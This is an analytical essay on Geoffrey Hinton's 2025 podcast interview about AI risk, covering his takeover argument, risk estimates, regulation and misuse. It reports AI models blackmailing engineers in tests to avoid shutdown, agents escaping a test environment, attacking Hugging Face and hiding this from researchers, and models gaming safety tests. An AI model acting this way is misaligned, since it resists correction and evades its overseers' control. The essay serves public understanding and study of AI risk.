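# Geoffrey Hinton's June 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO: its claims about AI risk, and how it spread

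## The interview, and why Hinton came to fear AI

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent some fifty years working on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. For much of that time, almost everyone else thought the approach was crazy. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. On 16 June 2025, the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett published a 90-minute interview with Hinton, then 77, on Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO. Hinton warned that people will use AI to do harm, that AI will put many people out of work, and that it may one day get rid of humans altogether. He often puts the chance of that last outcome at 10 to 20%, based on gut feeling.

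Bartlett, born in 1992, dropped out of university after one lecture, co-founded the social-media marketing company Social Chain in 2014 and became an investor on the BBC show Dragons' Den in 2021. He started the podcast in 2017 as a spoken diary about running a business. By 2025 it had become a series of filmed conversations, usually one to two hours long, with celebrities, business people, politicians and many guests who discussed health. Forbes put the audience at 50 million listeners a month in December 2024. The BBC World Service examined 23 of that year's health episodes, found potentially harmful claims in 15, and faulted Bartlett for not challenging a cardiologist who opposed COVID-19 vaccines. In the Hinton interview, Bartlett raises a few stock counter-arguments (AI will create new jobs, regulation will let China take the lead) but mostly doesn't question Hinton's numbers.

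The chapter times in the show's notes, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), divide the conversation roughly like this:

| Starts at | Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 2 | Opening trailer |
| 2:28 | 10 | Neural networks, Hinton's mission, the main kinds of risk, European rules |
| 12:29 | 18 | Misuse: cyberattacks, viruses, elections, echo chambers, autonomous weapons |
| 30:32 | 10 | Takeover, Hinton's regrets, his former student Ilya Sutskever, the pace of AI |
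| 40:08 | 16 | Job losses, superintelligence, inequality (and two minutes of advertising) |
| 56:35 | 15 | Why digital minds may beat biological ones; machine feelings and consciousness |
| 1:11:29 | 7 | The Google years and the departure (and two minutes of advertising) |
| 1:18:32 | 12 | Advice, family history, closing message |

The takeover warning depends on Hinton's reason for thinking that AI will outgrow people, but the chapter on that reason starts at 56:35 and lasts under three minutes. Someone who stopped after the part about jobs would have heard all the warnings and only a hint of the reason.

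### Neural networks, weights and superintelligence

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Numbers called weights store these strengths and hold whatever the network has learned. In the interview, Hinton describes each unit as voting on whether another unit should switch on, and he calls changing a vote from 2.4 to 2.5 "a little bit of learning" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

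From the 1950s, a rival school held that intelligence was mainly reasoning and that AI should therefore manipulate symbols by logical rules. Hinton's side got its public breakthrough in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs, which he built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The three set up a company and sold it to Google at auction. Hinton says he wanted several million dollars to provide for his son, who has learning difficulties, and was not going to earn that as an academic.

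Hinton uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much smarter than people and better than them at almost everything. Chess programs do not qualify, even though they already beat everyone at chess.

### How Hinton changed his mind

Some dangers of AI, such as autonomous weapons, had always seemed obvious to Hinton, but the possibility that it might become smarter than its makers had not. He tells Bartlett that other people saw this twenty years before he did, but neural networks were then so poor at vision and speech that worrying about it seemed silly. He changed his mind during "a eureka month or two" near the end of his decade at Google.

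Hinton came to fear AI partly because he watched language models improve. Google had systems much like ChatGPT about a year before ChatGPT came out, and one of them, PaLM, could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton had long treated that ability as a landmark, showing that a system "really does understand". This is a personal threshold, not a scored test, so readers who don't share his intuition have no particular reason to be persuaded by it.

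The other part came from an engineering project. Hinton was trying to save energy by running large language models on analog hardware. An ordinary digital computer uses a lot of power to force every signal into exact ones and zeros, so that a program runs identically on any machine. Analog hardware uses far less because it lets the physics of each chip do the calculating, but no two chips are exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a network trained on such a chip adapts to its irregularities, so what the network learns works only on that chip. If the chip breaks, the knowledge is lost. Hinton (2023) called this kind of computation "mortal" in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. A younger analog machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher.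 Brains have the same limitations. Hinton had set out to make AI more like biology, but he came away thinking that biological intelligence was at a disadvantage compared with digital intelligence.

Evidence from the time supports this account. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes a 2022 paper by Hinton that already contrasts mortal analog learning with digital weights, whose knowledge "does not die when the hardware dies". A University of Toronto report on a 2023 event, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, gives the same two causes: the rapid progress of ChatGPT and PaLM, and the advantage that digital systems get from copying.

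### Leaving Google

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, and the usual account is that he quit to warn the public about AI. Fortune (2023) reported, citing his interviews, that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". The notes to Bartlett's episode also say he left "to warn people about the rising dangers of AI".

In the conversation itself, Hinton gives his age as the main reason. "The main reason I left Google was because I was 75," he says, and he wanted to retire. He was finding it harder to program and making more mistakes. His wish to speak freely affected only when he left, because a conference was coming up. This was EmTech Digital, hosted by MIT Technology Review, where he told the audience "I'm sounding the alarm", as MIT Sloan reported. Google had not tried to stop him, and had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety in whatever way he liked. But he says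 that people who work for a big company censor themselves, and that it feels wrong to damage your employer even if you could get away with it. He also thinks Google behaved responsibly in holding back its early chatbots, though he allows that it may have been protecting its reputation.

Both versions come from Hinton, and he gave the one in this interview two years after he resigned, so it is unclear how much each motive mattered. The two are fairly easy to reconcile, but the interview does not support the idea that he resigned in protest.

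### The digital-copying argument

The engineering project left Hinton with an argument that he had been making in public since 2023. It runs as follows.

1. Digital chips execute a program identically, so one set of weights produces the same network on any number of machines.
2. An operator can therefore run many copies at once and give each a different part of the internet to read.
3. Each copy works out how its own reading should change its weights.
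4. The copies average these changes and all adopt the result. Every copy now carries something of what all the others read, and because their weights match again, the cycle can repeat.
5. People can't do this. Brains differ in their wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. What one person learns has to travel through sentences, and the listener's brain has to work out which connections to change.

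Hinton offers a rough model for the last step, though he says nobody knows how the brain really does it. In this model, a listener keeps predicting the next word and learns from surprises. The listener learns almost nothing from hearing "fish and chips", but "fish and cucumber" makes them wonder why anyone would say that.

Hinton says that digital systems are "billions of times better than us at sharing information", and his own figures imply an even larger gap. He puts a sentence at about 100 bits, a bit being a single yes-or-no choice, and human communication at perhaps 10 bits a second. If a network has a trillion weights and shares just one bit for each, every round of averaging moves a trillion bits, the equivalent of ten billion sentences. At 10 bits a second, a person would need a little over 3,000 years to say them without a break. Real systems usually store more than one bit per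 weight, which widens the gap.

But these figures are for bits moved, which is a poor measure of knowledge gained. Suppose one copy reads a thousand sentences, which hold 100,000 bits by Hinton's measure. The copy then sends out a trillion numbers, but all of them follow from the text and the weights that every copy already had, so the message contains at most 100,000 bits of new information about the world. Sending the text would have conveyed as much; averaging saves the other copies the work of reading it. For humans, counting bits understates the knowledge gained. "The bridge is out" is a very short message, but a driver who hears it can replan a whole journey, because the driver already knows about bridges, rivers and roads.

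A fairer measure is how much the copies read between them, which for a thousand copies is about a thousand times what one could read. Hinton used this measure in May 2023, when he told the BBC that it was "as if you had 10,000 people" and whatever one of them learned, all of them knew (Fortune, 2023). In the lecture abstract from that year, he wrote that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person". That is far less than billions, but it is still a very large advantage. The argument holds at that size and shouldn't rest on the larger figure.

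Knowing more is also different from being smarter, and Hinton tries to link the two with an argument about compression. GPT-4, he says, has something like a trillion connections against a brain's 100 trillion, yet it knows thousands of times more than a person. To fit that much into so few connections, he argues, training has to find what different things have in common and store the common part once. He once asked GPT-4, when it could not search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. A hotter heap makes heat faster, and more neutrons make neutrons faster. Hinton takes this as a sign that such systems will spot analogies that no person has seen, and so be more creative than people. This is weak evidence, because it is a single answer and somebody may well have made the comparison in the training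 text. And although GPT-4 stores more per connection, a person learns from a tiny fraction of the reading. Digital systems are clearly better at pooling experience, but that does not show that they get more out of each piece of it.

The strongest published objection comes from *Thoughts on Hinton*, an autumn 2025 newsletter essay from Cybernetic Forests, which argues that a language model models only "how people write online". If so, a thousand copies pooling what they learn would collect a thousand times more human writing but have no obvious way of getting beyond it. Hinton concedes to Bartlett that training on human data might somehow keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans.

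Hinton has since replied, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and can learn from the contradiction without new data. AlphaGo is an older example of a program that improved without new outside data. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, describes how it strengthened the connections that led to wins as it played against itself, until by 2016 it could beat the best human Go players.

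The reply seems to only partly answer the objection for questions about the physical world. There, a contradiction shows that some belief is wrong but not which one, and finding out may take an experiment. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can check its own answers, so the claim that human text limits AI looks weak. The copying argument then applies again, because one copy can share whatever it works out with the rest.

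### The claim that chatbots have experiences

About an hour into the interview, Hinton claims that chatbots that handle images as well as text already have subjective experiences, though his warnings about AI do not depend on this. He admits that very few people agree. He starts with a drunk who reports seeing little pink elephants. On Hinton's account, the drunk is saying what would have to be out in the world for his perception to be accurate, rather than describing objects in a private inner theatre. Hinton then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that points to the wrong place because someone has put a prism in front of the lens. When told about the prism, the chatbot replies that the object is really straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of its being off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using those words exactly as people do. On consciousness in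 general, he asks Bartlett to imagine replacing one of his brain cells with a tiny device that sends and receives the same signals. Bartlett agrees that he would still be conscious, and Hinton asks at what point he would stop being conscious as the rest of the cells were replaced.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gives grounds for doubting both examples. A language model learns to produce text like the text people write, and people often write about their experiences. The model is therefore likely to produce sentences like the prism one whether or not it experiences anything, so its words are not evidence of a mind in the way a person's usually are. In the brain-cell example, if every device passes on exactly the right signals, the person will keep insisting that he is conscious even if he isn't, so his insistence proves nothing. Such a device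 may not be possible anyway. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points to neurons that apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, which a silicon part does not have. Hinton could answer that once someone has described what a system perceives, says and does, there is nothing further inside it that could be missing. His attack on the inner theatre is meant to establish this, but his critics do not accept it. Schwitzgebel concludes only that nobody is yet in a position to know whether machines can be conscious.

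## The argument that AI could take over

Hinton tells Bartlett that most of AI's risks, and all of the short-term ones, come from people misusing it. He still talks mainly about takeover because so many people doubt it is a real risk. The worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a remark that jai quotes in a video script on the Effective Altruism Forum.

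Hinton never sets the argument out in order, but the transcript in The Singju Post contains all the parts:

1. Superintelligence is likely, probably in 10 to 20 years. It might come sooner, or it might take 50.
2. If a superintelligence wanted to get rid of people, they could not stop it.
3. Nobody knows whether developers can build one that will never want to.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will prevent a slowdown.
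5. So people should put enormous resources into safety research now.

Weaker premises would also support the conclusion. If there is even a modest chance of takeover, and research might lower it, the research is worth paying for. Proof that research can't help would undermine the conclusion. Hinton admits that "it might be hopeless", but thinks it would be crazy for people to go extinct because they couldn't be bothered to try.

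One objection to the second premise is that people could just switch the AI off. When Bartlett raises this, Hinton answers with the digital-copying argument, which is only partly relevant. Anyone who has stored a network's weights can run it again on new hardware, so destroying one machine would not be enough, but this doesn't show that people would fail to shut down every machine. Hinton also concedes that an AI would need people for a while to run the power stations. The premise is easiest to accept for a full superintelligence, which would by definition be better than people at anticipating the off switch, and is much less obvious for the weaker systems that come first.

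### Why an AI would want to get rid of people

In the interview, Hinton says little about why an AI would try to take over. He gave a reason in a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, which Ma (2026) summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. An AI with a goal works out subgoals, which are things it has to do to reach that goal. Staying in operation and gaining more control help with almost any goal, so very different AIs might pursue both. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

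Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Realising this helps only if the AI cares, and Hinton says of present systems that "their main concern is not our well-being". He adds that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control to get things done. Such a takeover might leave people alive and comfortable but no longer in charge.

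There is some evidence for the subgoals. In July 2025, Hinton cited models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). These were staged tests. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had given its model invented emails about an engineer's affair. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke out of a test environment and carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ma reports that the agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw, but that they also worked out how to collaborate and hid what they did from researchers. This is good evidence that an AI can get around human limits while pursuing an assigned goal, but it doesn't show that any of the agents wanted to get rid of people.

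### The four analogies

Hinton suggests that anyone who wants to know how a species lives once something smarter is in charge should "ask a chicken". The example shows that a less intelligent species can end up with its life entirely controlled by a smarter one. But people keep chickens to eat them, and an AI would not want to eat people. Chickens are also among the most numerous birds on Earth, so the comparison better supports the claim that humans could lose control than the claim that they could die out.

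Hinton had been comparing AI to a tiger cub since at least April 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). The cub is cuddly now, but its owner needs to be sure that it will never want to kill anyone once it is grown. This is a fair point about timing, since the harmlessness of a weak AI tells you little about a strong one. Hinton himself points out that the comparison fails because people know tigers grow up dangerous, since so much of their behaviour is innate, whereas nobody knows this about AI. Another difference is that a cub grows whether or not its owner approves, while AI has so far grown because companies chose to build bigger systems.

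Hinton's only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, who can't bear to hear it cry. The example shows that such control is possible, but it took a very long time to evolve and, as Bartlett objects, it doesn't work with all mothers. The control is also limited, since a baby can get itself fed but can't decide where the family lives.

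The last analogy is a company with a dim chief executive, probably the previous one's son, and a brilliant assistant who makes everything work. In the good version, he feels in charge and gets what he asks for. In the bad version, she thinks, "why do we need him?" The analogy is imperfect because a real chief executive can sack his assistant, and the law and the shareholders will back him up, but people would have no such backing against a superintelligence. The two versions also look identical until the assistant changes her mind, so a long run of good service would not prove that people were safe.

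### The 10 to 20% estimate

Hinton says he often gives a "10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out", and that this is "just gut". He hasn't become more confident since. In August 2026 he told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). A month later he said on the BBC's Newsnight that 10% was not unreasonable and 1% was silly, but that nobody knows how to calculate the figure, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近*, 2026). In October he told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific (Constantin, *'We're creating alien beings'*, 2026).

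The outcome and the period change from one statement to the next:

| Occasion | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett interview, June 2025 | 10–20% | AI wipes people out | None |
| Interview in Digital Watch, July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| CNN, August 2026, as Scribner describes it | 10–20% | Societal collapse | None |
| Newsnight, September 2026, in 凤凰网 | About 10% | AI kills everyone | 10 years |
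| Constantin's summary, October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" |

Some of the variation comes from other people's wording. For example, the presenter took the ten-year period from a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and put that warning to Hinton. But a society can collapse without everyone dying, and a catastrophe can be smaller than either, so the same percentage could be right for all three only by luck.

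It is also unclear whether the figure assumes that superintelligence arrives. In earlier talks, Hinton gave even odds of AI surpassing people within 20 years. Suppose his estimate is 15%. If that is the risk once superintelligence exists, the chance of a takeover within those 20 years is at most about 7.5%. If 15% is instead the overall chance for the period, the risk once superintelligence exists must be about 30%.

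In his closing message, Hinton says that unless people work out how to build AI that doesn't want to take over, "it's going to take over". If he means that literally, and superintelligence does arrive, his 10 to 20% estimate of the risk implies that he is 80 to 90% confident people will find a solution. Yet when Bartlett asks whether he is hopeful, he says he is agnostic. His remarks in a session with the evaluation group METR probably explain the mismatch. He said he was inclined to think people haven't got a clue, which would make 50% a good number, but he lowered it to 10 to 20% because other people think they do have some clue.

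Hinton says that some people put the risk below 1%, and that Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner who once worked under him, is sure people will stay in control. He contrasts them with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s and thinks it will kill everyone. Hinton calls both positions extreme and guesses that the risk is somewhere in between.

Splitting the difference between two extreme estimates isn't evidence, and the result depends on which kind of average is used. The ordinary average of 1% and 99% is 50%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 10%, close to Hinton's figure. But applying the same method to the chances of survival, 99% and 1%, also gives about 10%, when the two results should add up to 100%. Averaging is more useful when it covers many informed people who weren't picked for being extreme. Katja Grace and colleagues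 surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Hinton's figure is therefore unexceptional among experts, though most of them were presumably guessing too.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attacked the number in September 2026. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that it was "not grounded on science" and that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Huang is right that the number isn't grounded in science, and Hinton more or less agrees. But the claim about his predictions is plainly false. Hinton was right to bet on neural networks for decades when almost nobody else would, although he wrongly predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This doesn't show that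 10% is correct, but most people would also refuse at 1%, so there is a case for taking precautions even if his estimate is far too high.

### LeCun and Yudkowsky

LeCun gave his main reason in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and social animals a drive to compete for status, but nobody has to build either into a machine. LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a design for an AI that chooses its actions to meet a set of objectives, some of them hard-wired so that learning can't change them.

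The usual reply is that a machine with a goal has a reason to preserve itself, even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun thinks a hard-wired rule could prevent this. Perhaps it could, but someone would have to write rules that still work as intended when a much smarter system looks for ways around them. His design also differs from the systems companies sell, which learn their behaviour in training. The Hugging Face attack is therefore evidence against the idea that AI will be obedient by default, but it doesn't test LeCun's proposal.

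Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, three months after the Bartlett interview. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training rewards good behaviour, but the drives it produces may match what the developers wanted only in situations like those in training. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would use the world's resources for those goals, and people would die as a side effect. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. They call for an international ban on building such a system.

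Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that people may get only one attempt with a system capable of taking over, but said they can learn from weaker systems beforehand. This seems to me the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hinton. Hinton's hope rests on people being "pretty ingenious" and still being the ones who make AI. The events of 2026 fit both views. Investigators caught and studied the Hugging Face attack, which is the kind of warning Christiano had in mind. But Ma reports that OpenAI later disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

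### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton based a proposal on the relationship between mother and baby. He said companies should stop trying to keep AI submissive and instead give it "maternal instincts", so that it would want to care for people even when it was smarter than them. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as engineering models to protect people rather than accumulate power over them. Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do this.

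Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI. LeCun was more welcoming and called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, in which submission to humans and empathy are two of the hard-wired rules. So Hinton and LeCun, whom Hinton's friends and critics usually treat as opposites, agree on roughly what a safe AI would be like but disagree about how hard it is to make one.

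By October 2026, Hinton had explained the difficulty further, according to 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview. Developers can't just write in the rule "always love people". A model first learns from human text, which is full of lying and manipulation, and later training may teach it to pass safety tests rather than to be safe. Hinton compares this to raising a child among liars and then telling it to be honest. He suggests showing models mostly good behaviour at first and bad behaviour later. Researchers can at least try this, but it falls far short of giving a model a maternal instinct.

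### Regulation, and whether profit is a legal duty

Hinton tells world leaders that they need "highly regulated capitalism", with rules that make companies do good things for society in order to profit. He thinks ordinary people can do little except press their governments to force the big companies to work on safety, and he compares personal efforts to sorting plastic bags in the hope of stopping climate change. His ideal is a world government run by intelligent, thoughtful people, but "that's not what we got". Even Europe's AI rules exempt military uses.

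Hinton twice tells Bartlett that companies are legally bound to maximise profit, which is wrong as a statement of American law. The US Supreme Court said in 2014 that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 1919, in a case against Henry Ford, that a business exists mainly for its shareholders' profit, but courts rarely overrule directors who act in good faith. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025.

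Investors can still replace directors or take their money elsewhere, so the pressure Hinton describes is real. But executives who put speed before safety are making a choice, and they can't use a legal duty as an excuse. In March 2026, Hinton made a claim that doesn't depend on such a duty when he told Fortune that companies chase short-term profits and don't think about the endgame (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*).

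The fourth premise, that nothing will slow AI down, looks weaker than it did in June 2025. OpenAI and SpaceX have backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These are only proposals, and Hinton still thinks AI is too useful and too profitable to stop. He is more hopeful about governments, and has argued since 2023 that they could work together to prevent a takeover because it would be bad for all of them. He repeated this on Newsnight, but said they may not act in time.

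On 16 September 2026, Hinton addressed a private briefing for senators that Sanders had convened. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. He said the senators responded best to his comparison with medicines. A drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe before selling it, and he argued that AI companies should similarly have to satisfy independent evaluators. He likes to call regulation a steering wheel rather than a brake. The briefing left him slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who came were already worried.

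Approval before release may come too late to prevent a takeover, because an AI system can act as soon as its developer runs it, whereas a drug does nothing until someone takes it. Hinton similarly says that a stored model is inert and that the danger begins when the company switches it on to test it. The Hugging Face agents got out of a test environment, so a check at the point of sale would have missed them. In October, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter that addresses this problem more directly, calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures.

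### The timeline since June 2025

Hinton told Newsnight that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now expects it in 10 or less. His much shorter deadlines, such as the "couple of years to adapt" he gave the Guardian, refer to the time left to prepare, not to when superintelligence will arrive.

One reason to take the shorter range seriously is that AI now does part of the work of AI research. Hinton described discussing a 30-year-old algorithm of his with GPT. Within minutes, it found a problem in his idea, proposed an experiment, and ran it on a small dataset and then a larger one, which would once have taken a graduate student a week. Hinton still had to choose the problem and judge what the results meant. In September 2026 he co-signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper about what happens if such help speeds up the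 building of the next model, which then helps even more. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They called the evidence preliminary and listed things that could hold the process back, including computing power, data and training time.

The main reason to doubt this argument is AI's limited physical skill. Hinton defines superintelligence as better than people at almost everything, yet he expects plumbing to be a good job for another ten years or so. An AI could do enormous damage through computers without physical skill, but it would still need people to run the power stations.

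Progress since the interview makes the 50-year end of Hinton's range hard to defend and the ten-year end quite plausible. That should also raise his 10 to 20% estimate, because his hope depends on researchers finding a solution in time, and they now have less time. He has not changed the estimate, which is unsurprising because he based it on gut feeling.

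## The warnings about misuse and job losses

Besides AI takeover, Hinton names six nearer-term dangers. He introduces them as "the risks from bad human actors using AI", but some could arise without bad actors.

| Threat | Hinton's worry | Who would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI writes convincing scams and finds flaws in software | Criminals, hostile states |
| Engineered viruses | A small group designs a deadly virus cheaply | Cults, lone attackers, states |
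| Corrupted elections | Voters get manipulative messages tailored to them | Anyone with enough personal data |
| Echo chambers | News feeds show people more and more extreme material | Platforms that sell advertising |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Big countries invade small ones more often | Governments |
| Joblessness | One worker with AI does the work of several | Ordinary employers |

"Misuse" fits cyberattacks, viruses and election tampering, because someone intends harm. It fits less well when a platform divides a country just by trying to get more clicks, or when an employer uses software to answer letters, as its maker intended. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify, because Hinton is worried about weapons that work properly. The label matters because it suggests a remedy, such as training chatbots to refuse to help hackers, which would not help people who lose their jobs to chatbots.

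### The "factor of 12" in cyberattacks

Hinton tells Bartlett that between 2023 and 2024 cyberattacks "increased by about a factor of 12, 1,200%". He thinks this is probably because language models make phishing easier. Phishing means tricking people with fake messages, usually to get their passwords. The two figures differ slightly, since growing to 12 times the old level is a rise of 1,100%. That slip is trivial, and what the figure measures is a larger problem.

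In slides for a 2024 talk in Korea, *What Must Humans Focus on in the Era of AI Transformation (AX)*, Hinton had written that "Phishing attacks increased 1200% last year". The same figure appears in the title of a World Economic Forum video, *Phishing attacks are up 1,200%. AI is both the cause and solution*. It probably comes from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells phishing protection, which reported a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. Hinton names no source, so this is a guess based on how closely the numbers match. If it is right, one vendor's count of malicious phishing emails was turned into a count of all cyberattacks, and the dates were moved forward by about a year.

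SlashNext later reported another rise, of 856% in the 12 months to mid-2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Broader counts show nothing similar. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, observed almost five million attacks in 2023. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) gives 3.76 million for 2024 and 3.8 million for 2025. APWG counts phishing websites, so it would miss an increase in emails that led to the same sites. Complaints to the FBI also fell slightly, from over 880,000 in 2023 to nearly 860,000 in 2024, although reported losses rose by 33% to $16.6 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI: Cybercrime Losses Surpassed $16.6 Billion in 2024*. AI may have contributed to the higher losses by making scams more convincing, but there is no good evidence that cyberattacks in general rose twelvefold.

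Scammers cloned Bartlett's voice and mannerisms for paid adverts on Meta's platforms that promoted a fraudulent crypto scheme. Whenever Meta removed one, another appeared, and Bartlett heard from people who had lost money. Hinton has spread his children's savings across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brings one down.

### New kinds of attack by 2030

Hinton says some well-informed people believe that, perhaps by 2030, AI will be inventing kinds of cyberattack "which no person ever thought of". He may have been thinking of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Steinhardt gave the keynote at a lecture series that Hinton hosted in October 2024, and predicted that AI would be better than humans at cyber offence by the end of the decade. According to The Canadian Press' *AI will get better than humans at cyber offence by 2030* (2024), he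 reasoned that finding flaws means reading all the code behind a system, and AI doesn't get bored.

Progress has been faster than that. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Staff had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Until that April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The newer model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

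The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that public users face. Finding a new route into one network is also a smaller achievement than inventing a new kind of attack, since the route may only combine known techniques. Even so, 2030 now looks like a cautious date.

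The missing safeguards are also relevant to Hinton's worry about publishing the weights of big models, which he calls "extremely dangerous" in his slides. Few groups can afford to train such a model, and he compares that cost to the difficulty of making material for a nuclear bomb. Once the weights are public, anyone can adapt the model for crime at far less expense. They can also remove its safeguards, which would leave them with a model closer to the one the institute tested than to the one OpenAI sells.

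### Viruses, elections, echo chambers and weapons

Hinton says that AI already lets someone with modest skill in molecular biology create new viruses fairly cheaply, and that all it takes is "one crazy guy with a grudge". That went beyond the evidence at the time. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that the available AI tools could not design a new virus from scratch, and that anyone with a design would still have to make the virus in a laboratory. But the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, noted in 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Hinton expects governments to hold back for fear of retaliation and of the virus spreading to their own people, but those fears would not restrain a cult that wanted to destroy the world.

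Hinton worries that anyone with detailed data about voters could use AI to write messages that persuade them, for example, not to vote. He suspects this was part of Elon Musk's motive for seeking access to US government data, but admits he has "no reason other than common sense to think this". Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots on about 77,000 people in Britain in 2025 and found that a conversation with one could shift political opinions, but that tailoring it to the individual added little.

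The evidence on echo chambers is mixed. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a feed in time order for three months around the 2020 US election, the users' political attitudes barely changed. But a 2025 experiment on X found that showing people fewer hostile partisan posts made them feel slightly warmer towards the other party within ten days. Hinton has noticed an echo chamber in his own phone's news feed, where three-quarters of the stories are about AI, and he can't tell whether everyone else is talking about it too.

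Hinton says the danger of autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for powerful countries to invade, not that they might malfunction, as Bartlett suggests. He argues that losing robots would not cause the kind of protests at home that soldiers' deaths caused during the Vietnam War. He had just visited a friend in Sussex whose drone, which cost less than £200, followed him through the woods. His argument leaves out that cheap drones can also help defenders, as they have helped Ukraine resist a much larger invader.

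Hinton is right that the European Union's AI Act exempts military uses. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to civilians still has to follow the rules for that use. In his slides, Hinton expresses some hope for a treaty like the one on chemical weapons, but only after people have seen what autonomous weapons do.

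### How one worker could replace five

Hinton calls joblessness a "fairly urgent short term threat to human happiness" and thinks huge job displacement is "definitely more probable than not". He was less sure in his 2024 slides, where he used the heading "Massive job losses?" and gave a massive increase in what each person can produce as the alternative.

Hinton's main example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. A letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks the reply and sometimes asks for changes, which takes five minutes. She can answer five times as many letters, so the health service needs a fifth as many people like her.

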